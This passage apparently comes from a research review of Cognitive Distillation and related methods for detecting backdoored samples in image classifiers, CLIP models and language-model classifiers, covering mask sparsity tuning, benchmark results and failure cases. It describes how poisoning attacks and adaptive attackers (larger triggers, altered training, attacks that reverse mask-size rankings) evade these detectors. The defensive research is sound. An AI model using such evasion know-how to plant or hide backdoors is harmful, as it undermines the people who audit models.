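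For a new dataset, Huang and colleagues suggest computing masks for a small subset of images and choosing α so that the masks mainly cover the main object. Their example masks do this at α = 0.01. This check takes little work and should expose gross errors, such as masks that are empty or keep the whole image, but it relies on several assumptions.

Adjusting α until the mask covers the main object assumes that the model recognises clean images by that object. In the 2017 experiments, a classifier relied on a spoon to recognise "chocolate sauce". A user who adjusted α until the mask reached the jar would replace a correct explanation with a more plausible one. This adjustment also makes the masks weaker evidence about the model. If someone chose α so that the masks cover horses, their doing so cannot support the claim that the model looks at horses.

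The advice also assumes that the images in the subset are clean. A random sample of 20 images from a training set with 5% poisoning has a 64% chance of including at least one backdoored image. At a good value of α, the mask of such an image should miss the main object. A defender who notices this and lowers α until every mask looks right could remove the difference in mask size that the detector needs.

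A mask's appearance is only loosely related to how well it detects backdoors. In the test of β, masks that looked very different detected backdoors about equally well. Some images, such as satellite photographs of farmland, also have no main object to check the mask against.

Phang and colleagues applied the same idea more systematically to the networks they trained to produce masks. They tried random combinations of weights and kept the one whose masks best matched boxes people had drawn around objects. The best values depended on the objective. For example, the best smoothness weight was 0.05 for one deletion objective with a fixed classifier, but 0 for another with a classifier that kept training alongside the masks. When they combined deletion and preservation for a fixed classifier, the best sparsity weight was 10 for deletion and 1 for preservation. Using a numerical score makes the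 choice reproducible, but masks still score well for covering the object, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Their training procedure also guards against empty masks by applying the sparsity penalty to a preservation mask only while the classifier still labels the masked image correctly. Once the mask has removed too much, the penalty no longer pushes it to remove more. Cognitive Distillation could use the model's original prediction instead of the correct label, so it would still need no labels. If removing the object changed the predicted class, the penalty would then switch off before a clean image's mask became empty, as the mask did at α = 0.2 in the linear example.

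### Checks without known poisoned samples

A defender who has no confirmed backdoored images cannot compute an AUROC, but can still rule out bad values of α. The simplest check is to optimise masks for the same random subset of images at several values of α and look at the mask norms. If most of the norms at a given α are close to zero or to the maximum, they cannot separate backdoored images from clean ones. For 1,000 images and five values of α, this check takes 500,000 forward and backward passes, the same number as ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10.

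*BAN* (2024), a method for detecting backdoored models, sets its sparsity weight this way. It learns a mask over a network's deep features instead of pixels, to separate the features that support normal predictions from those that might belong to a backdoor. In an example on CIFAR-10, the mask's largest possible norm was 8,192.

| Sparsity weight | Mask norm | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
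| 0.5 | 8,131 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 7,898 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 597 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.3% |

The mask's norm changes little over most of the range, then drops sharply between 0.7 and 0.8. A weight below 0.7 leaves almost every feature in the mask, so the paper recommends a higher one, which can be chosen without knowing anything about the backdoor. The abrupt change resembles the linear example, in which the clean mask goes from 100 pixels to none as α passes 0.1. A defender who tried only widely spaced weights could miss the transition.

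Running the masked images through the model also helps. If many of them no longer receive their original class, α is probably too high. In the linear example, this check would rule out α = 0.2, because the empty mask reduces the clean image's score from 10 to 0. The check doesn't detect an α that is too low, because a mask that keeps the whole image preserves every prediction.

The defender can also compare the rankings at neighbouring values of α. In the linear example, the backdoored image's mask norm is 4 at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.2, while the clean image's falls from 100 to 0. If an image's mask norm is small and stays nearly constant as α rises, the model's output therefore depends on a few strong pixels. Those pixels could be a trigger or a small natural detail that the model relies on heavily.

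None of these checks measures detection directly. To do that, a defender can plant a backdoor of their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, use this approach to tune a detector for language models that act as classifiers. Their detector searches for words that push the model towards one class, and a weight λ penalises words that resemble the natural features of that class. To choose λ, they proceed as follows:

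1. Make copies of the suspect model and fine-tune some of them on clean examples.
2. Fine-tune other copies on examples that carry a known trigger, the meaningless text "nb cf", with a randomly chosen target class.
3. Run the detector on all the copies with a range of values for λ.
4. Keep the value that finds the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the copies without one.

If the suspect model already contains a backdoor, the planted one is added alongside it. With ten copies of each kind, the procedure chose λ = 30. In one test on questions in seven categories, the version that searches over actual words found 38 of 40 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. With λ = 0, it found none of the poisoned models and flagged all the clean ones. The triggers in this test differed from the planted one, so the chosen weight also worked on backdoors that the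 tuning had not included.

The same idea can be applied to α, because the defender in Huang and colleagues' setting controls the training. The defender could add a patch to a few hundred images, relabel them, train a separate copy of the model and choose the α that best separates the planted images from the rest. A few real backdoored images among the rest would distort the comparison only slightly. The chosen α would be most reliable for triggers similar to the planted one, so it would make sense to plant a full-image trigger as well. The copy's logits should also have about the same scale as the original model's, or the α chosen on the copy will not suit the original.

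### Later methods with fewer settings

Other researchers have tried to make the result depend less on the size of the mask. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) wanted to find backdoored images without clean samples or a hand-set threshold, and they judged that Cognitive Distillation needs clean samples to be accurate. Their method builds on an earlier observation that brightening a backdoored image, by multiplying all its pixel values by 2, 3 and so on up to 12, often leaves the prediction unchanged, while the prediction for a clean image tends to change.

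The test fails when brightening destroys the trigger, or when a dark object remains recognisable. Pal and colleagues therefore apply a mask before brightening the image. They learn one mask for all the images they currently suspect, using a sparsity penalty modelled on the one in Cognitive Distillation. They then use the mask to update the list of suspected images, and repeat both steps. Each image scores +1 for every brightness level at which the prediction stays the same and −1 for every other. An image counts as backdoored if its average score is positive, so its prediction must stay the same at six or more of the 11 levels.

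With a patch trigger and 10% poisoning, this fixed threshold caught every backdoored image on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It wrongly flagged 15.6% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 1% on ImageNet. Against DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image, the AUROC was only 57.50%. The method removes the threshold but keeps a sparsity weight. Because the mask's size is no longer the score, that weight affects the result only by changing which pixels the shared mask keeps.

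Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the sparsity penalty altogether. Their method looks for the internal components of a language model that produce a certain behaviour, such as individual neurons. Fong and colleagues had avoided α by fixing the mask's area, which requires a new search for each area. Arora and colleagues instead draw a new size k at random for every training step and learn one set of scores that has to work for all sizes. The mask for size k is

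m_i = σ(s_i + c_k)

where s_i is the learned score of component i and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The procedure chooses the constant c_k so that the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, for example, the masks are:

| Size k | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every component's value rises with k, but their order never changes, so a user can cut off the ranking at any size without further training. Older mask methods have to train a new mask for each sparsity level. Arora and colleagues found that this took about 50 times as much computation in their comparison. They needed to tune only the learning rate for coarse components such as attention heads.

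Using such a ranking on pixels would still require a rule for converting it to one number per image. One option is the smallest size that restores a given share of the original output, much like Fong and colleagues' smallest sufficient area. In the first linear example, restoring 90% of the score takes 3.6 pixels for the backdoored image and 90 for the clean one, and restoring 50% takes 2 and 50. The backdoored image needs fewer pixels at both thresholds, as it should, and doubling the model's outputs does not change this. However, the rule does not solve the problem of cancellation. The clean image with the added +3 and −3 pixels can reach 90% of its score with only three pixels, fewer than the backdoored image needs.

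## Why backdoored samples get small masks, and the evidence

A trigger that covers 16 pixels should get a small mask, because the mask needs to keep little else. The reason is less obvious for a trigger that covers the whole image, but Huang and colleagues found small masks for both kinds. Their explanation is that a trigger predicts its label more simply than natural features do.

### The simplicity hypothesis

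Masks were computed for eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a separate ResNet-18 trained for each. Three attacks used small triggers: a checkerboard patch, a watermark and a few scattered pixels that differed between images. The masks picked out these triggers. The other eight attacks changed the whole image, and their masks were small too, with faint, scattered pixels that mostly missed the main object. On a clean image, the mask was large and covered the object.

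One of the eight, a clean-label attack, adds a corner patch as well as noise across the image, so its small masks are less surprising. The other seven have no such patch. Their triggers include a blended picture of Hello Kitty, a warp and an Instagram filter.

Horses differ in pose, colour and background, so a model has to combine many cues to recognise them. A trigger always comes with the same label, so the model can rely on any fragment of it that appears consistently. If the trigger is the Hello Kitty picture, the model might respond only to the outline of one ear. The evidence for the five steps of this argument is uneven.

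| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The model learns to answer the trigger with the target class | Measured: average attack success of 97.9% |
| The trigger is easier to learn than natural features | Measured for some triggers, doubtful for others |
| Part of the trigger is enough | Partly measured |
| Backdoored images therefore get smaller masks than clean ones | Measured, with exceptions |
| The masks are smaller because the trigger is simpler | Conjectured |

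Huang and colleagues introduce the last step as a conjecture, but they summarise the same experiments as revealing that backdoor correlations are simpler. Their only measure of simplicity was the mask, so the main evidence for the explanation is the same small masks it is meant to explain.

Other work supports the second step for some triggers. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shallow branch to a deep network and trains the two together. The shallow branch fits the trigger faster despite having less capacity. As the loss falls, the deep branch receives little gradient from triggered images. It still learns the trigger eventually unless the defender intervenes.

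However, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, note that models need more epochs to learn triggers that vary between images, such as warps. Huang and colleagues' results show that such triggers can still get small masks. Huang and colleagues also tested the detector from Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images whose training loss is low in the first 20 epochs. Against the warp, its AUROC was 56.66%, little better than guessing, while CD-L's was 95.69%. If the masks are small because the triggers are "simple", then "simple" must mean that a small part of the trigger is enough to produce the model's output, not that the trigger is quick to learn.

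### Cutting triggers down

To test whether part of a trigger is enough, Huang and colleagues removed the pixels that the masks had left out:

1. Learn a mask for each backdoored training image.
2. Set every mask value above 0.05 to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Keep the triggered pixels where the mask is 1 and restore the clean pixels elsewhere.
4. Train on the images with these reduced triggers, then test with the original, full triggers.

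In symbols, the new training image is

x′ = m ⊙ x_triggered + (1 − m) ⊙ x_clean

For the eight full-image attacks, this reduced the trigger from 100% to about 40% of the image. The success rate stayed almost the same for every attack, rising slightly for the warp, the periodic stripes and an optimised-noise attack.

This result supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. It shows that 40% of a trigger is enough to teach a model the backdoor, but the test images carried full triggers, so it doesn't show that 40% is enough to activate it. On a 32×32 image, 40% is about 410 pixels, or 25 times the area of a 4×4 patch. The mask norm can be much lower than 410, because that count includes every pixel with a mask value above 0.05, even those the mask kept only faintly.

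The experiment also lacked a comparison with an equally large random selection of pixels. An attack called Adaptive-Blend suggests that this comparison matters. As Pal and colleagues describe it, the attacker cuts the Hello Kitty picture into 16 pieces, uses half of them in training and shows all of them at test time. When Yuan and colleagues ran this attack, it succeeded 66% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, even though no learned mask chose the pieces. Full-image triggers may therefore be so redundant that many different parts would work. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the mask found the part the model uses.

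### Detection across 64 models

In their main study, Huang and colleagues tested 64 models with 5% of the training images poisoned. The study covered 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, but not every combination. They ran 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with five architectures, which accounts for 55 of the models. They ran only the patch attack on the GTSRB traffic signs, and two attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with two architectures.

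The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. Each combination of attack and dataset counts once.

| Detector | Sign of a backdoored image | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-L | Small mask, matching logits | 96.45 | 94.90 |
| CD-F | Small mask, matching deep features | 92.66 | 91.74 |
| Frequency | Unusual frequency pattern | 84.62 | 82.51 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Low loss early in training | 83.61 | not applicable |
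| Activation Clustering | Separate cluster of deep features | 82.60 | 73.21 |
| STRIP | Prediction survives mixing with other images | 78.61 | 75.96 |
| Spectral Signatures | Outlying deep features | 63.83 | 49.58 |

The Frequency average covers only CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues did not test that detector on GTSRB because they had trained it on GTSRB images with synthetic triggers, and the larger ImageNet images would have required another detector. On CIFAR-10 alone, CD-L averages 95.55% on the training sets and 93.58% on the test sets, still about 11 percentage points ahead of Frequency.

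The strength of the mask norm is its consistency across very different triggers. Against three attacks that change an image's style, CD-L scored at least 88.96%, while STRIP scored below 60%. But STRIP did better against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, with 97.89% compared with CD-L's 94.03%.

It was less consistent across networks. The next table shows CD-L's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 training sets for five of the attacks. PARN-101 stands for PreActivationResNet-101.

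| Trigger | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | PARN-101 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.73 | 74.10 | 96.34 |
| Hello Kitty (Blend) | 97.46 | 99.92 | 98.40 | 97.89 | 73.66 |
| Style transfer (DFST) | 92.53 | 98.42 | 81.15 | 76.85 | 95.83 |
| Smoothed pattern (Smooth) | 86.37 | 97.78 | 93.08 | 83.18 | 95.05 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.73 | 95.71 | 99.06 | 87.34 | 99.62 |
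| Average of all 11 attacks | 95.9 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 90.3 | 95.8 |

CD-L's AUROC was below 90% for seven of the 64 models, all of which appear in this table. It never fell below 50%, so CD-L did not reverse the ranking on any training set.

The simplicity hypothesis does not fully explain the patch row. All five networks had the same trigger and label, and the attack success rate was 100% on each, yet the AUROC ranged from 74.10% to 100%. Mask size must therefore also depend on how a network processes the image, or on how well the weights α and β suit its outputs. Huang and colleagues ran the reduced-trigger experiment on ResNet-18, the architecture on which their detector worked best.

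The AUROC doesn't account for how rare poisoned images are, so Huang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged images that are backdoored, averaged over thresholds, and guessing would give 5% here. CD-L averaged 76.78% on the training sets, compared with 51.96% for Activation Clustering. Against the warp on ResNet-18, CD-L scored only 37.00%, despite an AUROC of 95.71%. It scored 12.78% against the patch on PARN-101 and 9.30% against Hello Kitty on GoogLeNet.

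The AUROC fell most between training and test sets for the clean-label attack, from 98.75% to 85.31%. On GoogLeNet it fell from 99.25% to 65.27%, and the trigger worked on only 53.6% of test images. When the trigger fails, there is no reason to expect a small mask. This explains only part of the drop, because the AUROC also fell on the other four networks, where the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

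Huang and colleagues trained all of these models without data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, because it can weaken backdoors. Most practical classifiers use augmentation, so the study does not show how well the mask's norm works under ordinary training.

### A second group's results

Yuan and colleagues compared Cognitive Distillation with their own detector, using PreActivationResNet-18. They poisoned 10% of the training set for most attacks and 5% for clean-label ones, and reported detection and false-alarm rates at a single threshold. On CIFAR-10, Cognitive Distillation caught 76.76% of poisoned images on average but also flagged 32.18% of clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 84.21% and wrongly flagged 34.63%. They suggested that the norms for clean and poisoned images were too similar.

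The threshold was probably part of the problem. A threshold based on clean images should flag a similar share of clean images whatever the attack, but on CIFAR-10 that share ranged from 0% to 79.77%. In one Tiny ImageNet test, the method flagged over 99% of both clean and poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which tests Cognitive Distillation on models that match images with text, prefers the AUROC because a suitable threshold is hard to set in practice.

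A better threshold would not have fully separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, though. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, 22% of the poisoned images had norms above the threshold and 44% of the clean ones had norms below it. Each of those poisoned images therefore had a larger norm than each of those clean ones, the reverse of what the method expects. These pairs make up 0.22 × 0.44, or about 10%, of all pairs of a poisoned and a clean image, so the AUROC was at most about 90%. Huang and colleagues reported 100% for the patch on ResNet-18, a closely related network. The difference in poisoning rate may have contributed, but the near-perfect result does not seem to carry over easily to another setup.

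### Poisoning rate and unlearning

Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10%. Detection remained good throughout, though it dropped slightly at poisoning rates above 5% for the Hello Kitty, style transfer, smoothed pattern and warp attacks. At 1%, most attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the test included effective backdoors at a low poisoning rate.

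Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the poisoning rate. They look for a group of unusual images, so their results depend on how large the group is. A mask depends only on one image and the trained model, so the poisoning rate can affect it only through training. The drops at high rates may mean that a model learns more of a trigger when more of its training images contain it, though nobody has tested this.

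Huang and colleagues also used the mask norms to help remove backdoors, by choosing the suspect and clean groups for Anti-Backdoor Learning. On average across 11 attacks and five networks, CD-L put more backdoored images into the suspect group and left fewer in the clean group than that method's original selection rule or the other detectors. It also led to the lowest average attack success rate afterwards, followed by CD-F.

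Newer detectors can avoid flagging samples in clean datasets by first checking whether any class looks poisoned. SCR, from 2026, removed no images from three unpoisoned training sets and detected at least 98% of poisoned samples in every setting tested.

A defender who deletes suspected samples and retrains needs to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. Pal and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet subset in which 10% of the images carried a faint blended pattern. They removed 93.5% of the poisoned images, which left the trigger in about 0.7% of the remaining set. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 89.29% of the time. With a patch trigger, they found every poisoned image, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.08%.

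### One mask for all suspects

Pal and colleagues detected backdoored images with mask-aware scaled prediction consistency (MSPC), their 2024 method that learns one mask for all suspected images and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same when the images are brightened. They built on the idea that the part of a trigger a model needs is small, and added that this part might be in the same place in every image.

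With the current suspects fixed, the method updates the mask m by solving

minimise over m: average of KL( f(x) ‖ f(n · (x − τ) ⊙ m) ) + λ‖m‖₁

The average runs over the suspects x and the brightness factors n, and λ is the sparsity weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The method subtracts τ = 0.1 from every pixel because brightening can wash out a trigger. Without the subtraction, a pixel of 0.15 reaches the maximum of 1 at sevenfold brightness and then looks the same as white. With it, the pixel starts at 0.05 and reaches only 0.6 at twelvefold brightness.

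The table compares AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 0.3%.

| Attack | Brightening without a mask | MSPC | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83.18 | 95.14 | 99.96 |
| Blended pattern | 50.32 | 95.26 | 99.56 |
| Warp | 72.59 | 93.31 | 89.59 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 33.13 | 90.46 | 13.78 |
| Style transfer (DFST) | 35.24 | 57.50 | 76.76 |

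With the mask, a test that had been useless against the blended pattern became a good one. This fits the idea that a fixed region contains enough of the pattern in every image to determine the prediction. STRIP was more accurate against the patch and the blended pattern, but it needs clean images to set its threshold, and it ranked most Adaptive-Blend images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The exception is style transfer, which recolours each picture according to its content. There may therefore be no single region that works for all of them, and MSPC's results varied widely between runs. CD-L avoids this limitation by learning a separate mask for each picture. It reached 98.42% on ResNet-18 against the same attack at 5% poisoning, and Pal and colleagues took their poisoned images from Huang and colleagues.

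### Small masks without an attacker

In their study of face photographs, Huang and colleagues used mask size to look for biases in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Nobody had planted a backdoor in it. They trained one classifier per attribute on top of a shared ResNet-18, then selected the 0.5% of faces with the smallest masks for each classifier. To see what these faces had in common, they calculated a score for every other attribute j:

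s = (share of j among selected faces − share of j among all faces) / max(share of j, 1 − share of j)

Both shares in the denominator refer to the full dataset. If 15% of all faces had blond hair but 92% of the selected ones did, the score would be (0.92 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 0.91.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores. Earlier research had identified both as shortcuts for gender in this dataset. Being male was also strongly associated with several kinds of beard, and makeup with arched eyebrows, with scores beyond ±0.8.

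Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender, and Huang and colleagues inferred that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colours. This does not follow, because a group selected for blond hair will contain few people with brown or black hair anyway. The scale is also lopsided, since an attribute that 20% of faces have can score as high as 1 but no lower than −0.25.

Gender may also confound the main result. If the classifier needs fewer pixels to recognise women than men, most of the selected faces will be women, and makeup will be common among them even if the classifier does not use it. Comparing the selected women with all women in the dataset would show whether blond hair and makeup matter apart from gender. Still, the method recovered a known bias without any information about what to look for.

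A small mask therefore indicates an easy prediction, whether or not a trigger made it easy. Huang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend examining samples with small masks even in a dataset without backdoors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as one kind of shortcut, which an attacker creates by distorting the training data.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, hats were pasted onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels, and the trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Some natural objects act like triggers even without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis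 ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". On this view, Cognitive Distillation relies on the assumption that natural features need more pixels than triggers, and it will wrongly flag clean samples where that is untrue.

The same problem exists in models that classify program code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examined their natural backdoors, which arise from clean but biased training data. Certain tokens were strongly correlated with a label, and removing one of these from a reconstructed trigger weakened the trigger much more than removing other tokens did.

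Pal and colleagues found a weaker shortcut in a clean CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. When they brightened the photograph ninefold, only a yellow patch remained, but the model still classified it as a cat. The prediction stayed the same when they pasted the patch onto a black or slightly noisy background, but not when they pasted it onto another photograph. A preservation mask might keep only this patch and get a very small norm, even though the patch cannot override the rest of a photograph as a trigger does. A defender could rule out such weak shortcuts by pasting the pixels that a mask keeps onto other photographs, but would still mistake a tennis ball for a trigger.

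### Rival explanations

Models may be more confident about triggered images, but confidence alone cannot explain why CD-L produces small masks for them. CD-L matches logits, and doubling the logits is equivalent to halving the sparsity weight, which tends to make masks larger. High confidence could make masks smaller if they had to preserve only the probability of the predicted class, because the search could remove many pixels while barely lowering that probability, for example from 99.99% to 99.9%. Comparing backdoored and clean images with similar logits would show how much confidence affects mask size.

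Another possibility is that the model ignores everything around the trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports an experiment that placed objects on ten backgrounds. The model's confidence in clean objects fluctuated, while its confidence in trigger objects stayed steady. If a model uses the grass to help recognise a horse, the mask has to keep some grass, but the mask for a checkerboard trigger can leave out the background.

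Khaddaj and colleagues offer a related account, in which the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as the gain from one more training example that contains it:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average margin in favour of the correct label on images with the feature, after training on k such images. For a backdoored image, the attacker's label counts as correct. The estimate of g(k) comes from 100,000 models trained on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. The margin on triggered images rose as the subsets included more of them, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

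They then used labels showing which images were poisoned to check whether estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones. It did in seven of eight setups, with AUROCs between 97.0% and 99.9%. In the eighth, the subsets already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, and the AUROC was 60.9%. Smaller subsets raised it to 99.34%. The detector they built on this idea, which does not use these labels, scored between 74.4% and 95.5%.

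A feature's strength does not depend on its area, and a hat can be a strong feature without being small or simple. All of these accounts predict a small mask for patch triggers, because the patch is small, but they differ on full-image triggers. If the model only ignored the rest of the picture, the mask could be as large as the trigger. The simplicity hypothesis predicts a much smaller mask, and the evidence for this is the sparse masks and the ResNet-18 experiment with triggers cut to 40%. Repeating that experiment with random pixels, and using the reduced triggers at test time as well, would be a much stronger test.

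## Where the mask norm stops separating the samples

A small mask norm exposes a backdoored image only if the model needs fewer pixels to produce the attacker's output than to make an ordinary prediction. This condition can fail if the trigger is large or barely works, or if the model still needs the rest of the image. In models that match images with captions, backdoored images have had larger masks than clean ones.

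### Stress tests by the method's authors

Huang and colleagues tested CD against an attacker who knows about it. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network on which CD-L had performed best.

Making the trigger larger or more visible reduced the AUROC. In tests with the patch and the blended Hello Kitty picture, the trigger escaped detection only when it was about as large as the main content of the image, and anyone looking at such an image would notice the trigger. The result also counts somewhat against the simplicity hypothesis. If a model needs only a small part of any trigger, enlarging the trigger should make little difference to the mask. Detection got worse, so mask size seems to depend partly on trigger size.

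Weaker triggers were also harder to detect. Poisoning fewer images hurt CD less than it hurt the other detectors, but CD became less reliable when the visibility of the Hello Kitty picture fell below 2%. Poisoning fewer images and making the picture fainter both lowered the attack success rate.

The last test let the attacker control the training process as well as the data, which the usual threat model rules out. The altered training pushed the model to be equally sensitive to small changes everywhere in a triggered image. The outcome depended on the trigger:

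- **Patches, scattered pixels and Hello Kitty (five attacks).** The AUROC stayed above 80%. Huang and colleagues count this as a failed evasion, but CD-L had scored at least 99.85% against all five on an ordinary ResNet-18, so detection may have dropped considerably. The simple patch still worked every time, so any drop there cost the attacker nothing in attack success.
- **Style changes (three attacks).** The masks did get larger, but the attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time. For the Instagram filter, the success rate fell from 99% to 15.6%.
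- **Optimised noise, stripes and warps (three attacks).** CD could still detect the backdoored images, even when the attack success rate was low.

This training method acts on the gradient, while a mask depends on the effect of removing whole regions. The test is therefore weak evidence of how CD would perform against other strategies. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports an attack whose backdoored images had larger mask norms than clean ones on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the pattern CD relies on.

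### When the model still needs the object

The 2023 tests assumed that a trigger always leads to one target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger instead makes the model predict the class after the true one. With the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, a horse with a checkerboard is classified as a "ship" and a frog with the same checkerboard as a "horse". The model has to recognise both the animal and the checkerboard to give these answers. A preservation mask would have to keep both, so there is no reason to expect it to be smaller than the mask of a clean image.

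Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, tested this assumption with Grad-CAM saliency maps, measuring the size of the highlighted region by its L1 norm. For a patch trigger with one target class, the region was concentrated around the patch and much smaller than for a clean image. The region moved away from the trigger and became larger than for a clean image in the all-to-all versions of the patch and warp attacks, and in an untargeted attack, which gives each triggered image a random label. These comparisons use example images, and Grad-CAM rather than learned masks, so they cast doubt on the assumption behind CD but don't measure how often CD would fail.

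Image generators raise a similar problem. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) points out that detectors for classifiers assume the trigger dominates the output. A backdoor in an image generator may change only one object or small area of the picture, while the rest still follows the user's prompt. So a mask that preserved the whole output would have to keep most of the prompt.

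### Larger masks in CLIP

The most extensive evidence of failure comes from CLIP models. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, using captions collected from the web instead of class labels. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

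The four researchers who developed CD wrote *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* with Yige Li, who had led the work on Anti-Backdoor Learning. They trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the CC3M dataset. In most attacks, they added a trigger to some images and replaced those images' captions with ones about bananas. CLIP is so vulnerable to such attacks that adding a patch to 0.01% of the images, or about 230, was enough for a 100% success rate.

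They tested two image encoders. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16×16-pixel squares and relates them to one another. The table shows CD's AUROC and the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: AUROC | ViT-B-16: success | ViT-B-16: AUROC |
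|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 97.17 | 99.8 | 8.40 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0 | 48.68 | 19.0 | 50.30 |
| Instagram filter | 78.7 | 98.33 | 41.4 | 95.36 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 83.8 | 99.19 | 12.2 | 45.69 |
| Hello Kitty (Blend) | 75.9 | 99.64 | 95.8 | 96.36 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 67.3 | 99.06 | 82.9 | 80.05 |
| Trigger from an image generator (BLTO) | 98.3 | 97.60 | 13.2 | 77.87 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 99.34 | 28.5 | 61.89 |
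| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 95.33 | 36.2 | 51.70 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100.0 | 99.99 | 100.0 | 54.63 |

All but one of the ResNet-50 scores are high, but the study computed them with CD's rule reversed (described in an appendix). Backdoored images tended to have larger masks than clean ones, so the study treated a large norm as suspicious. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the AUROC under the original rule, which for the patch trigger is 2.83% with ResNet-50 and 91.60% with ViT-B-16. The original rule therefore works for this trigger on ViT-B-16 but ranks almost every pair of backdoored and clean images in the wrong order on ResNet-50. The two models also differed in poisoning rate, 0.01% for ResNet-50 and 0.1% for ViT-B-16.

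The mask norm carries information in these models, but the researchers had to know which images were backdoored to choose whether a high or low norm should indicate a backdoor. The right choice could also differ between encoders.

The direction seems to be stable, at least for ResNet-50. The study repeated nine of the attacks on two other web datasets, CC12M and RedCaps. Every score was above 90%, except on the clean-label attack.

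A defender could try to avoid the choice by flagging both very large and very small masks. The results for the stripes on ViT-B-16 suggest that one attack can produce both. The AUROC of 80.05% means that most backdoored images had larger masks than most clean ones. However, catching 95% of the backdoored images would have required flagging 99.79% of the clean ones, so at least one backdoored image in twenty had a smaller mask than nearly every clean image.

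### What could explain the failures

The study offers a tentative explanation for the clean-label result. In the other trigger attacks, the new captions all follow a few templates, so the model learns a strong link between the trigger and one keyword, much as it would with a class label. In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves those captions unchanged. As a result, the model sees the trigger with many different captions, which "might affect the optimization of the mask".

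The study did not test this explanation, and the last attack in the table gives some reason to doubt it. That attack also varies the captions, pairing one chosen image with many real captions that mention bananas, yet CD scored 99.99% with ResNet-50. But every poisoned sample contains the same image, so the score mostly reflects where one image's mask ranks in the dataset. Neither the 99.99% nor the 54.63% on ViT-B-16 is strong evidence about the attack in general. CD also did better against the clean-label attack on CC12M (78.29%) than on RedCaps (57.04%), although the captions were varied in both.

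The explanation doesn't cover the other failures. Some of the weak results on ViT-B-16 might reflect backdoors that the model had barely learned, since the warp succeeded only 12.2% of the time and the attacks with three triggers 28.5% and 36.2%. But the patch gave a reversed ranking even though it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and CD detected the Instagram filter well even though it succeeded only 41.4% of the time.

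The study also does not explain why masks for backdoored images should be larger. It used a sparsity weight of 0.001 and a smoothness weight of 100 for every encoder. One untested explanation is that this sparsity weight was too high for ResNet-50 and emptied the clean masks before the backdoored ones, as in the linear example of a reversed ranking. Optimising masks at several sparsity weights on the same model would test this.

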